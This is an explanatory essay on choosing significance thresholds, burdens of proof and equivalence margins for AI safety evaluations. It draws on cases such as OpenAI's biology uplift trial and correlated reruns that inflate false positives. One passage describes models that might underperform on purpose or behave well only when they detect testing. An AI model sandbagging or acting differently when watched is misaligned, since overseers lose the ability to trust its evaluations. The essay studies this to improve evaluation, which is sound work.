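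A shortage of suitable people can also limit sample size. Testing whether a model's advice leads patients to make worse decisions requires patients, and judging whether its instructions for a dangerous procedure would work requires specialists. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists resource constraints among six ways to justify a sample size. A team can defend a small sample on these grounds, but it still has to choose how to divide the resulting risk of error between false positives and false negatives.

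Esarey suggests softening that choice by deriving several predictions from a theory and requiring all of them to succeed. If two predictions are statistically independent, testing each at about 0.07 gives a joint false positive rate of 0.005. With three, each can be tested at 0.17. If the theory is right and a single test has 50% power at 0.005, two equally sensitive tests at 0.07 would both succeed about 70% of the time. The team has to name all the predictions beforehand and report any that fail. The independence assumption is weak in studies of models, because two measures of one model's behaviour, such as how often it deletes files and how often it hides having done so, will tend to rise and fall together. If they always did, the joint false positive rate would be 7% instead of 0.5%.

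The extra cost of a stricter threshold therefore ranges from a few dollars to the price of several more training runs, and a single default alpha doesn't reflect that difference.

### A threshold for each study

Lakens and colleagues want researchers to drop the label "statistically significant" and to choose and justify an alpha for each study before collecting data. They want the same justification for the sample size, the power, the hypotheses being compared and any assumed prior odds. Other researchers can then judge these choices, ideally while the study can still change, as when a journal reviews a plan before the experiment begins. The resulting alpha may be higher or lower than 0.05. Experimenters who use animals, for instance, have to weigh the risk of a false positive against the number of animals used. *How to justify your alpha* (Benning, 2018), a guide by one of the co-authors,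 first covers whether a study needs an alpha at all, then the study's goals and the smallest effect of interest, and only then the choice of alpha.

The idea of choosing a threshold by the consequences of each error is as old as the Neyman-Pearson test. Lakens (2019) recounts how Neyman, in 1933, imagined a researcher who would be reluctant to reject an important null hypothesis and might set alpha at 0.01. Another researcher, looking for any new line of development, would worry less about a false positive and might use 0.1. The usual target of 80% power comes from similar reasoning. The psychologist Jacob Cohen considered false positives roughly four times as serious as false negatives, so a study with an alpha of 5% could tolerate a 20% chance of a false negative. He hoped researchers would ignore the convention whenever they had reason to choose a better figure.

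Acting on very weak evidence can be justified when a false positive would do little harm and there is no good alternative. Lakens describes a talk by an official who helped decide which treatments German health insurance would cover. Her group approved a therapy on poor evidence, knowing that its benefit was probably a false positive. But the therapy cost very little, carried almost no risk and was used in places such as prisons, where there was no good alternative.

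Benjamin agrees that when a test determines what someone will do, the threshold should balance the two error rates according to how serious each error is. He objects to using this approach in most research, where scientists weigh evidence and update their beliefs without having to choose a particular action. Justin Esarey, on the same panel, pointed out that research also involves many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to publish a paper or put it on a syllabus. Both descriptions fit studies of model behaviour. A company that tests a prompt before release has to decide whether to release it, while an academic group that publishes the same comparison does not know who will use it or for what.

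### Minimising, balancing and adjusting for sample size

*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) gives a procedure for choosing alpha. The researcher states the smallest effect worth detecting, calculates the false negative rate for that effect at every possible alpha, and picks the alpha that minimizes the average of the two error rates. If one error is worse or one hypothesis is more plausible, the researcher uses a weighted average instead.

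*Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025), a guide to software that performs this search, gives an example. Suppose researchers run 2,000 studies with 64 participants per group, and an effect of half a standard deviation exists in half of them. At an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 80%, they will get 50 false positives and 200 false negatives. An alpha of 0.10 minimizes the total errors, with 100 false positives and 122 false negatives, or 222 errors instead of 250. The best alpha falls to 0.033 if a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, and rises to 0.25 if the effect is four times as likely to exist as not.

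The best alpha also depends on sample size. For the same effect size, when the null and alternative hypotheses are equally likely and both types of error are equally costly, Lakens found that the best alpha was 0.13 with 50 participants per group, 0.051 with 100 and 0.009 with 200. A large study can greatly reduce its false positive rate while losing little power, but a small study would lose too much.

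A second method is to balance the errors by choosing the alpha at which the two error rates, weighted by cost, are equal. In the example with 64 participants, that alpha is 0.11, and the total error is barely higher than the minimum. Balancing is generally less efficient, but it is easier to explain to someone who has to agree to the error rates.

A third method lowers alpha as the sample grows, without estimating costs or prior odds. It addresses Lindley's paradox, in which a result from a large study can be significant and still favour the null hypothesis, as in the earlier example of 31 events in a particle detector. Suppose the team ran each prompt 2,732 times. A true difference of 5 points would then produce a result of about 5.6 standard errors. A result of 1.96 standard errors would be significant at 0.05, yet about 110 times as probable if the prompts did not differ as if they differed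 by 5 points. For a stated spread of plausible effects, Lakens and Maier's software finds the alpha below which every significant result favours an effect. With 100 participants per group and the default spread, that alpha is 0.046. This prevents significant results from favouring the null, but it sets only a minimum standard, because a Bayes factor just above 1 is hardly evidence for an effect.

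### The best cut-off for the two prompts

For a simple test, the search for the best alpha has an exact solution. Let the team with 683 runs per prompt use a one-sided test, which asks only whether prompt B is worse. The result, z, scatters around 0 if the prompts do not differ and around δ if the planned effect exists. For a difference of 5 points, δ is 2.80 standard errors. The expected cost of error is

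P(no effect) × cost of a false positive × α + P(effect) × cost of a false negative × β,

where β is the false negative rate. Raising the cut-off slightly reduces the first term and increases the second. At the best cut-off, the two changes cancel out. This happens where the bell curve around δ is R times as high as the curve around 0, with

R = prior odds of no effect × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative).

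At any z, the ratio of the two heights is e^(δz − δ²/2). Setting this equal to R and solving for z gives the best cut-off:

z = δ/2 + ln(R)/δ.

| R | One way to arrive at it | Best cut-off | One-sided alpha | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Even odds; a false negative costs ten times as much | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 1 | Even odds and equal costs | 1.40 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 5 | Even odds; a false positive costs five times as much | 1.97 | 0.024 | 20% |
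| 10 | Odds of 10:1 against an effect; equal costs | 2.22 | 0.013 | 28% |
| 50 | Odds of 10:1 against; a false positive costs five times as much | 2.80 | 0.003 | 50% |

The usual two-sided cut-offs, 1.96 for 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005, are best when R is about 5 and 51, respectively. Someone who accepts Cohen's ratio of four to one and thinks an effect is as likely as not has an R of 4, so the 0.05 threshold is close to right for this experiment. If the team must choose between these two cut-offs, the stricter one has the lower expected cost once R exceeds about 13. R reaches that level when a false positive is a third more costly than a false negative at the prior odds Benjamin and colleagues assume for psychology, or 13 times as costly at even odds.

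A developer deciding whether to keep prompt B may well weigh the errors the other way. If missing a real rise in deleted files would be ten times as bad as needlessly rewriting a prompt, then even with odds of 10:1 against an effect, R is 1 and the best alpha is 0.08. As R approaches zero, the best alpha approaches 1, which means acting regardless of the data. Lakens cites an analysis of koala conservation in which the best policy was always to assume that the population is declining and intervene. Similarly, if making the model ask for confirmation before it deletes anything has almost no downside, the team should do that and skip the experiment.

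The ratio of the two heights is the Bayes factor for the planned effect, so rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the Bayes factor exceeds R minimises the long-run harm from errors. This partly answers Lakens and colleagues, who doubt that strength of evidence should determine error rates. In this case, minimising the harm from errors leads to a threshold for strength of evidence, which depends on the harm each error does and the prior odds.

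### More data, less disagreement

When runs are inexpensive, the team can also increase its sample size. Quadrupling the sample to 2,732 runs per prompt halves the standard errors, so δ doubles to 5.60. The best one-sided alpha is then 0.008 at R = 1/10, 0.0026 at R = 1 and 0.0007 at R = 10, and the false negative rate is below 1% in all three cases. With 683 runs, the same values of R gave alphas from 0.28 down to 0.013. With the larger sample, two people who differ a hundredfold about costs or plausibility can both accept a strict threshold, and few results would fall between their cut-offs.

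If both errors are equally bad and the effect is as likely to be real as not, the best cut-off in the larger experiment is 2.80, almost exactly that of a two-sided test at 0.005. Benjamin and colleagues argued for this threshold because hypotheses in fields such as psychology have low prior odds. A team that can easily collect more data can arrive at the same threshold without assuming that most of its hypotheses are wrong, because it has enough runs to make both errors rare. This holds only if the effect of interest stays at 5 points. If the team uses the extra runs to look for a difference of 2.5 points, δ returns to about 2.80 and the best alphas return to those in the table.

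Miller and Ulrich modelled whole fields in which researchers choose both alpha and sample size, while the total number of participants stays fixed. Every true positive adds to a field's knowledge and every false positive subtracts from it. With 10,000 participants, effects of half a standard deviation, and a false positive that cancels out one true positive, the best policy is to run studies of 135 people at 0.005 if 10% of hypotheses are right, but studies of 70 people at 0.05 if 15% are right. Across the false-positive penalties they tried, 0.005 did better when fewer than about 10% of hypotheses were right, and 0.05 did better above about 40%. In between, the better threshold depended on how much a false positive subtracted. Effect size hardly mattered, presumably because researchers who can choose their samples will use larger ones for smaller effects.

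A small change in the assumed share of right hypotheses can therefore reverse the recommendation, and nobody has published such a share for studies of model behaviour. Miller and Ulrich suggest that experienced researchers estimate their own from the proportion of their past tests that were significant:

share of real effects = (proportion significant − α) / (power − α).

Suppose a team has tried 200 variants of a prompt at an alpha of 0.05 with 80% power, and 16 of them, or 8%, had a significant effect. The estimated share of variants with a real effect is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, which corresponds to prior odds of 1:24. Automated experiments leave complete logs, so a team that studies models is better placed to make this estimate than most psychologists are. But if the team forgot the failed variants, or tried several analyses on each, the proportion of significant tests would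 be too high, and so would the estimate.

### Can authors choose the costs that suit them?

A danger of letting authors choose their own threshold is that they will choose one that gives the result they want. Mudge and colleagues unintentionally show how easy this would be. They reanalysed a textbook comparison of crop yields on three types of soil, which had a p-value of 0.025. If a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative, the best alpha is 0.007, and if the two are equally serious, it is 0.014. The result is not significant at either threshold. If a false negative is four times as serious as a false positive, the best alpha is 0.028 and the soils differ significantly.

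Another reanalysis covered tadpole numbers in eleven mountain lakes. The study was so small that the best alpha lay between 0.19 and 0.32, which made a p-value of 0.14 significant. Mudge and colleagues admit that the sample was too small for any strong conclusion and say only that the data favoured a difference over no difference. That is reasonable as a forced choice between two actions but would be misleading as a claim of discovery, which supports Benjamin's distinction between decisions and evidence.

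Their procedure sets alpha after the data are in because it uses the observed variability, although they insist that researchers choose the smallest effect of interest beforehand. An author who already knows that p = 0.025 could therefore make the result significant by rating false negatives as serious enough to raise alpha above that value. Researchers can prevent this by recording the cost ratio, the prior odds and that effect size before the first run, as Lakens and colleagues require.

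Numbers recorded early can still reflect the interests of whoever chose them. When a developer tests its own model, a false positive delays the release, while users bear much of the harm of a false negative. With 683 runs per prompt, a developer whose R is 50 would use an alpha of 0.003, and a critic whose R is 1/10 would use 0.28, though both could have chosen R honestly. Miller and Ulrich asked colleagues how much harm a false positive does relative to the benefit of a true positive, and the answers ranged from 2 to 200. They conclude that people outside the research, such as journal editors or funders, should set these values.

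A fixed default would also leave authors some discretion. Mudge and colleagues point out that someone who wants a particular verdict at 0.05 can get it by choosing the sample size, and they ask whether industries should be free to run environmental studies too small to detect anything but extreme damage. A developer that ran each prompt only 100 times would have a 19% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at an alpha of 0.05. At 0.005 the chance would be 4%, so a stricter default would help a developer that wanted to miss the rise.

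Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, doubts that anyone can reliably find the best alpha. In calculations for a Covid drug, using published prices, the best alpha ranged from nearly 0 to 0.13 depending on the assumed benefit and the share of effective treatments. Aisbett proposes testing at several levels chosen in advance, each tied to a different action. In an example about diets for overweight dogs, a significant result at 0.05 leads the researchers to approach local vets, one at 0.01 leads the sponsor to publicise the diet, and one at 0.001 leads the sponsor to manufacture the food. Stakeholders who disagree about costs can each act at their own level. If the relative cost of the two errors is the same at every level, the expected cost of testing at several levels lies between those of the best and worst single thresholds.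 Testing this way can be a poor compromise when the levels are far apart. In one version of the Covid example, testing at 0.25, 0.05 and 0.001 together cost $301 per patient, against $108 for 0.05 alone.

As a simpler safeguard, a team can use the formula for R to find and report the value at which its verdict would change. In the original experiment, with a planned effect of 5 points, this break-even R is the Bayes factor of about 17 calculated earlier. A reader whose own R is lower should treat prompt B as worse, and one whose R is higher should wait for more data. The developer and its critic can then argue about costs without arguing about the result. A team could still manipulate the break-even R through its choice of planned effect. With 10 points instead of 5, it would be about 1, so the figure means little unless the team fixed the planned effect before it saw the data.

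## Whether danger or safety has to be proved

A developer can gain from running each prompt only 100 times because the null hypothesis is that the two prompts do not differ. Critics then have to prove danger, and a small experiment rarely gives them enough evidence. The developer could instead use the null hypothesis that prompt B is dangerous, and keep the prompt only if the data reject it. Alpha would then limit the chance of keeping a dangerous prompt, rather than the chance of finding a difference that does not exist.

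| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no hazard | The system is hazardous | A false alarm | A missed hazard |
| The hazard is at or above a stated level | The hazard is below that level | A false assurance | A safe system that fails the test |

If danger has to be proved, lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 makes false alarms rarer, but with a fixed sample the test misses more hazards. If safety has to be proved, the same change makes false assurances rarer, but with a fixed sample more safe systems fail the test.

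*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, whereas most AI research shows what a system can do. This is a good reason to require proof of safety when someone claims that a system is safe, but not when a researcher claims to have discovered that a certain prompt makes models deceptive. In both cases, the null hypothesis should be the opposite of what the researchers want to show.

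### How many clean runs rule out a rate of 1%

Suppose the team wants to claim that its model takes an unsafe action in fewer than 1% of runs. The null hypothesis is then a rate of 1% or more. If the rate is exactly 1%, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is 0.99^n, and any higher rate makes a clean record less likely still. The team can therefore reject the null hypothesis if every run is clean and 0.99^n is no greater than alpha, which requires

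n ≥ ln α / ln 0.99.

The right-hand side is 298.1 at an alpha of 0.05 and 527.2 at 0.005, so the team needs 299 clean runs at the first threshold and 528 at the second. For other low rates, the number of clean runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate when alpha is 0.05, and 5.3 divided by the rate when alpha is 0.005. Ruling out a rate of one unsafe action per 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs at 0.05 and 53,000 at 0.005.

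A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, can still fail this test. It has a 74% chance of completing the 299 runs required at 0.05 without an unsafe action, but only a 59% chance of completing the 528 required at 0.005. If half of 100 models have a rate of 1% and half have a rate of 0.1%, about 37 of the better models and two or three of the worse ones pass at 0.05, so about 6% of the passes are false assurances. At 0.005, that share falls below 1%, but only 29 of the better models pass.

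The team can reject fewer good models by planning a longer test that allows one unsafe run. This test needs 473 runs at an alpha of 0.05 and 740 at 0.005. A model that is unsafe in 0.1% of runs would then pass 92% of the time at 0.05 and 83% at 0.005. The team has to adopt the rule before it sees any failures.

The choice of alpha can decide such a verdict. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested how often its evaluation procedure accepted a signal where none existed. It found no such errors in 20 components, which gave a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate. This was below the 20% tolerance set in advance, so the paper declared safety confirmed. At an alpha of 0.005, the upper limit would be 23.3% and the same result would fail.

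Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts. A clean record on all of them is enough to reject a harm rate of 1% at the 0.05 level, but rejecting it at 0.005 would take eight more prompts. Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean record favours one harm rate over another. A clean record on AdvBench is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000, even a clean record on 100,000 prompts would be less than twice as probable if the rate were halved.

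Kaur adds that at a rate of 1%, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. Both results favour the lower rate, and one harmful output in 520 prompts does so by a factor of about 7.

For rare harms, Kaur recommends tests that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. If a red team, a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure would be 9 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to give equally strong evidence if unsafe models responded harmfully 0.1% of the time and safe models 0.05%. But if the red team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and the approach is hard to apply because nobody knows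 the real ones for a new model.

### What a clean record leaves open

The 299 runs put an upper bound only on the rate at which the scoring script reports unsafe actions. If the script catches half of all unsafe actions, 299 runs with none reported rule out a true rate of 2% or more, but they don't rule out 1%.

The limit also covers only the kind of prompt that the team sampled, and only as an average. If one request in 200 is of a type that always makes the model delete the wrong files, and the model is otherwise safe, its unsafe rate is 0.5%. The team could truthfully claim a rate below 1%, but a user who makes that type of request every day would have the wrong files deleted every day. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may also appear only after release (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

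A stricter alpha does not solve the harder problem of a model that behaves differently when tested. Google DeepMind has argued from evaluation results that its model lacks the situational awareness and stealth needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with even modest strategic awareness could underperform on purpose. The results would then give only a lower bound on its abilities. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, 528 clean runs reveal little more about its behaviour in use than 299 do.

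The same review notes that engineers usually have to show failure probabilities of around 10^-9 for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by testing alone. Showing it at an alpha of 0.05 would take about three billion runs without a failure. Reversing the null hypothesis can therefore set a standard that no test can meet. A developer who wants to claim safety at that level needs other evidence, such as controls that limit what the model can do.

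### Why "not significant" is not evidence of safety

*PresenceBench* (2026) evaluated a method for adapting a model's answers to the user's state. Six of 72 responses failed a safety check with the method, compared with 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116, or 0.579 after correction for multiple comparisons). But the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a reduction of 0.6 percentage points in the failure rate to an increase of 15.7. *PresenceBench* rightly drew no conclusion about whether the method was harmful.

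To support a claim that a change does no important harm, researchers need a margin, the largest difference they are willing to treat as unimportant. They then use a non-inferiority test to try to show that the new version is not worse by as much as the margin.

1. Before collecting data, the team sets a margin of 2 percentage points.
2. The null hypothesis is that prompt B's unsafe rate exceeds prompt A's by 2 points or more.
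3. The team runs each prompt 500 times and observes the same rate, 10%, under both. The difference is zero, with a standard error of 1.9 points.
4. The observed difference is 2 / 1.9 = 1.05 standard errors below the margin, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.15.

The team observed no difference, but it can't reject the null hypothesis because 500 runs per prompt are too few to exclude a rise of 2 points. If the prompts are equally safe, the team needs about 2,800 runs per prompt at an alpha of 0.05, or 5,300 at 0.005, for an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. A developer who hopes that nobody will find a problem therefore no longer benefits from running small experiments.

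An equivalence test supports the stronger claim that a difference lies within the margin in both directions. The standard method uses two one-sided tests of the hypotheses that the difference is at or above +2 points and that it is at or below −2. The researcher claims equivalence only if both tests reject, which means the larger of the two p-values must be at or below alpha. Running two tests requires no correction. If the true difference were 2 points or more, the researcher could falsely claim equivalence only if the first test wrongly rejected, which happens with a probability of at most alpha. For the two prompts, the same 80% chance of success takes about 3,900 runs each at an alpha of 0.05 and 6,700 at 0.005.

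Researchers can also get the result of two one-sided tests from a confidence interval. At an alpha of 0.05, both tests reject when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. At 0.005, both reject when the whole 99% interval does. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the 95% interval, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.025 in each direction.

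A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models to test whether scaffolds, the software that lets a model work in several steps, affect safety benchmark results. Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points, within which a difference would count as negligible. One scaffold, which lets the model reason and call tools in a loop, lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. This effect was significant (p = 0.017) but within the margin. Another scaffold, which splits a question into parts, lowered the score by 7.3 points, which was significant and too large to ignore. Changing the format of some factual questions made a difference of 1.0 point that was neither significant nor demonstrably within the margin. From p-values alone, readers could not tell that only one scaffold had a large effect,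 and they could mistake the uncertain format effect for no effect.

These results are averages over several models and benchmarks. On questions that test for sycophancy, the scaffold that splits questions lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. Showing equivalence on average would therefore be poor grounds for deploying a particular model.

### Choosing the margin

The results of these tests depend heavily on the margin, and a careless choice can make any change look safe. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets the margin before the data are seen, using the smallest difference of practical interest or a tolerance already stated, and notes that US regulators expect the same of drug trials. The guide for engineers recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number.

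*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a medical precedent, the CAP-IT trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. The trial's researchers would accept a lower dose if the 90% interval excluded a rise of 8 percentage points or more in the risk of a bad outcome. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The lower dose would also have passed at an alpha of 0.005, because the upper end of a 99% interval would have been about 6 points, still below the limit of 8.

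A margin in percentage points can be far too wide for rare behaviour. Two points is a modest change when the starting rate is 10%, but it would let a rate of 0.1% rise to almost 2.1%, about twenty times as high. In a product that handles a million tasks a day, that would allow up to 20,000 more unsafe actions a day. For rare harms, it makes more sense to limit the ratio of the new rate to the old one, or the absolute rate under the new version.

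Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because a researcher can pick one wide enough to contain the interval. *PRISM* (2026) reports that all five of its comparisons fell within a margin of 7 points. A reviewer suggested that margin after the researchers had seen the outcomes, so they label the result exploratory.

Researchers can also report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a test of what language models can report about their own computation. For two prompts that each produced unsafe actions in 10% of 500 runs, the margin would be 3.1 percentage points at an alpha of 0.05 and 4.9 at 0.005. Readers can compare that margin with the largest difference they consider tolerable. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) provides theory for such margins, treating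 each possible margin as a separate null hypothesis that the effect is at least that large.

### OpenAI's trial and the disputed correction

The dispute over whether danger or safety has to be proved became public in January 2024, when OpenAI released *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The paper reported a trial of whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, helped people find dangerous biological information. The participants, 50 biology experts and 50 students, each completed five written tasks. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers.

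On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for each measure, task and group of participants, and found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction. It summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift".

The correction for multiple comparisons made the main result non-significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have needed no correction. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and dividing 0.05 by 50 gives a threshold of 0.001. With 25 people per condition, an effect must be about 1.2 standard deviations for a test at that threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 0.05, an effect of about 0.7 would be enough. OpenAI said that the trial could detect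 only very large effects, and that cost, time and the danger of spreading the information had kept the sample small.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the correction was wrong. He said Bonferroni guards against fishing through many unrelated results, but this trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also pointed out that a nonsignificant result doesn't prove the null hypothesis, especially with 25 people per condition. He called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the correction as the main target of public criticism.

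Marcus is right on both points, but some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He noted that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance if each task were a coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. He also highlighted a task on which 4 of 25 experts reached a high score with the model and 1 of 25 without it. A one-sided exact test of those counts gives p = 0.17, and he picked the task out of several. OpenAI's footnote doesn't resolve the dispute either, because a single test of total accuracy is convincing only if someone chose that measure before seeing the data. Marcus was right to propose a new preregistered study.

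OpenAI also had doubts about its own method. It wrote that modern statistical methods are mostly designed to limit false positives, while a false negative may be far worse in evaluations of model risk, because the evaluation is supposed to work as a tripwire. This concern supports a looser alpha if the null hypothesis is that the model gives no help, for the reasons described earlier, but a stricter one if the null hypothesis is that the model gives dangerous help.

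OpenAI could not easily have run the reversed test, because it did not know how much extra help would be dangerous and so had no margin. Marcus argued that even a tiny effect could be disastrous in this field. If so, the tolerable margin is close to zero, and no trial of a practical size could show that a model is safe. Without a margin, readers drew their own conclusions. A LessWrong post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on the viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although it included the caveat that the trial could not detect small effects.

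### A larger trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work rather than written answers in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models for eight weeks. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model. The preregistered primary outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks, and the null hypothesis was that the models gave no help.

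Only 4 of 77 people with models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759, far above both the 0.05 and 0.005 thresholds. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and had planned for 90% power at an alpha of 0.05 with about 75 people per group. At an alpha of 0.005, they would have needed about 130 people per group for the same power, and with 75 the power would have been about 64%. The low success rates reduced the trial's power more than the stricter alpha would have. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

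People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (p = 0.025). Unlike OpenAI's trial, this one did not correct for the number of tasks, because Hong and colleagues argued that each tested a separate skill. Even without this correction, no task reached significance in the full sample.

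Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42. If the statistical model and its prior assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that access has any benefit.

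Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures. How well the data support that depends on what counts as substantial. The data easily exclude the planned effect, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. A 95% interval for the difference on the primary outcome reaches a gain of only about 7 points, and a 99% interval about 10. But the pooled estimate does not exclude a doubling of novices' success rate, since its 95% interval reaches 2.62 times the rate without the models, and a 99% interval would reach roughly 3.2 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large absolute gain in these conditions, but it leaves open a relative gain that could matter if many people tried.

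It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

### What developers set out to prove in 2026

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. *Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, Bloomberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI was similarly planning on the assumption that new models can pose a high risk.

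Anthropic's reports often argue that a model is safe by comparing it with another model. The *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison with a reference system as an accepted form of safety claim.

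They have the form of a non-inferiority claim, and a statistical version would need a margin and a fixed reference system. If each model may be up to 2 points worse than the one before it, five releases can add up to a 10-point decline even though every comparison is acceptable. Comparing each release with the same baseline avoids this.

In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty is consistent with requiring proof of safety. If the null hypothesis had been "no hazard", greater uncertainty would have made it harder to reject.

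Safety becomes harder to prove as models improve. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone", where the company could no longer simply rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. The essay adds that this judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 puts less weight on ruling particular capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can use evidence that no single test captures, but it has no alpha, so nobody can say how often it would give a false assurance.

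## Whether a test keeps its stated error rate

The choice between 0.05 and 0.005 matters only if tests produce false positives at about those rates. When the calculation behind a p-value doesn't fit the way a team collected its data, the true rate can be many times higher than alpha, even if the team ran a single planned test. A critic of the 0.005 proposal could therefore object that researchers are debating whether to accept 1 false positive in 20 or 1 in 200 while their tests produce 1 in 3. This objection is especially strong for language models, because a test that counts every rerun of a scenario as a new observation can produce tiny p-values from repetition alone.

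### Twenty samples from one scenario

Suppose the team writes 200 scenarios, uses 100 with prompt A and the other 100 with prompt B, and runs the model 20 times on each scenario, for 2,000 runs per prompt. Say that under either prompt the model never takes an unsafe action in 73 of every 100 scenarios, and takes one 37% of the time in the other 27. The average rate is 10%, but two runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Their correlation, ρ, is the variance of the scenarios' rates divided by the variance of a single run, which here is 0.027 / 0.09 = 0.3.

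With m samples per scenario, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Each run has its own random variation and shares some with the other m − 1 runs of its scenario. For m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 runs per prompt are worth about 299 independent ones. The true standard error is √6.7, or 2.59, times what the team would calculate by treating the runs as independent. At a stated alpha of 0.05, the cut-off of 1.96 calculated standard errors therefore equals only 0.76 true ones, and the false positive rate is 45%. At a stated alpha of 0.005, the cut-off of 2.81 equals 1.08 true standard errors, and the false positive rate is 28%.

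Taking more samples per scenario makes the naive test worse. With 200 per scenario, its false positive rate is 80% at a threshold of 0.05 and 72% at 0.005. The tenfold increase in runs raises the effective sample size only from 299 to about 330, because 100 scenarios can't provide more information than 100 / 0.3, or 333, independent runs, however many times the team reruns them. To keep the naive test's true false positive rate at 5% with 20 samples per scenario, the team would need a threshold of about 4 × 10^-7, close to the five-sigma rule of particle physics.

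The p = 0.017 result from 500 runs per prompt is just as fragile. If those runs were 20 samples from each of 25 scenarios, with different scenarios for each prompt and the same ρ, the p-value would be about 0.36.

Errors of this kind appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. That would turn a stated 5% error rate into a true rate of 24 to 43%, and a stated 0.5% into 9 to 26%. A ρ of 0.3 may also be too low. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran six models five times each on nine benchmarks and found a median correlation of about 0.75 between runs on the same item. At that value, the team's 2,000 runs would carry about as much information as 131 independent runs. Benchmark questions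 may produce more repeatable behaviour than scenarios about deleting files, so the team should estimate ρ from its own data.

### Averaging, pairing and modelling

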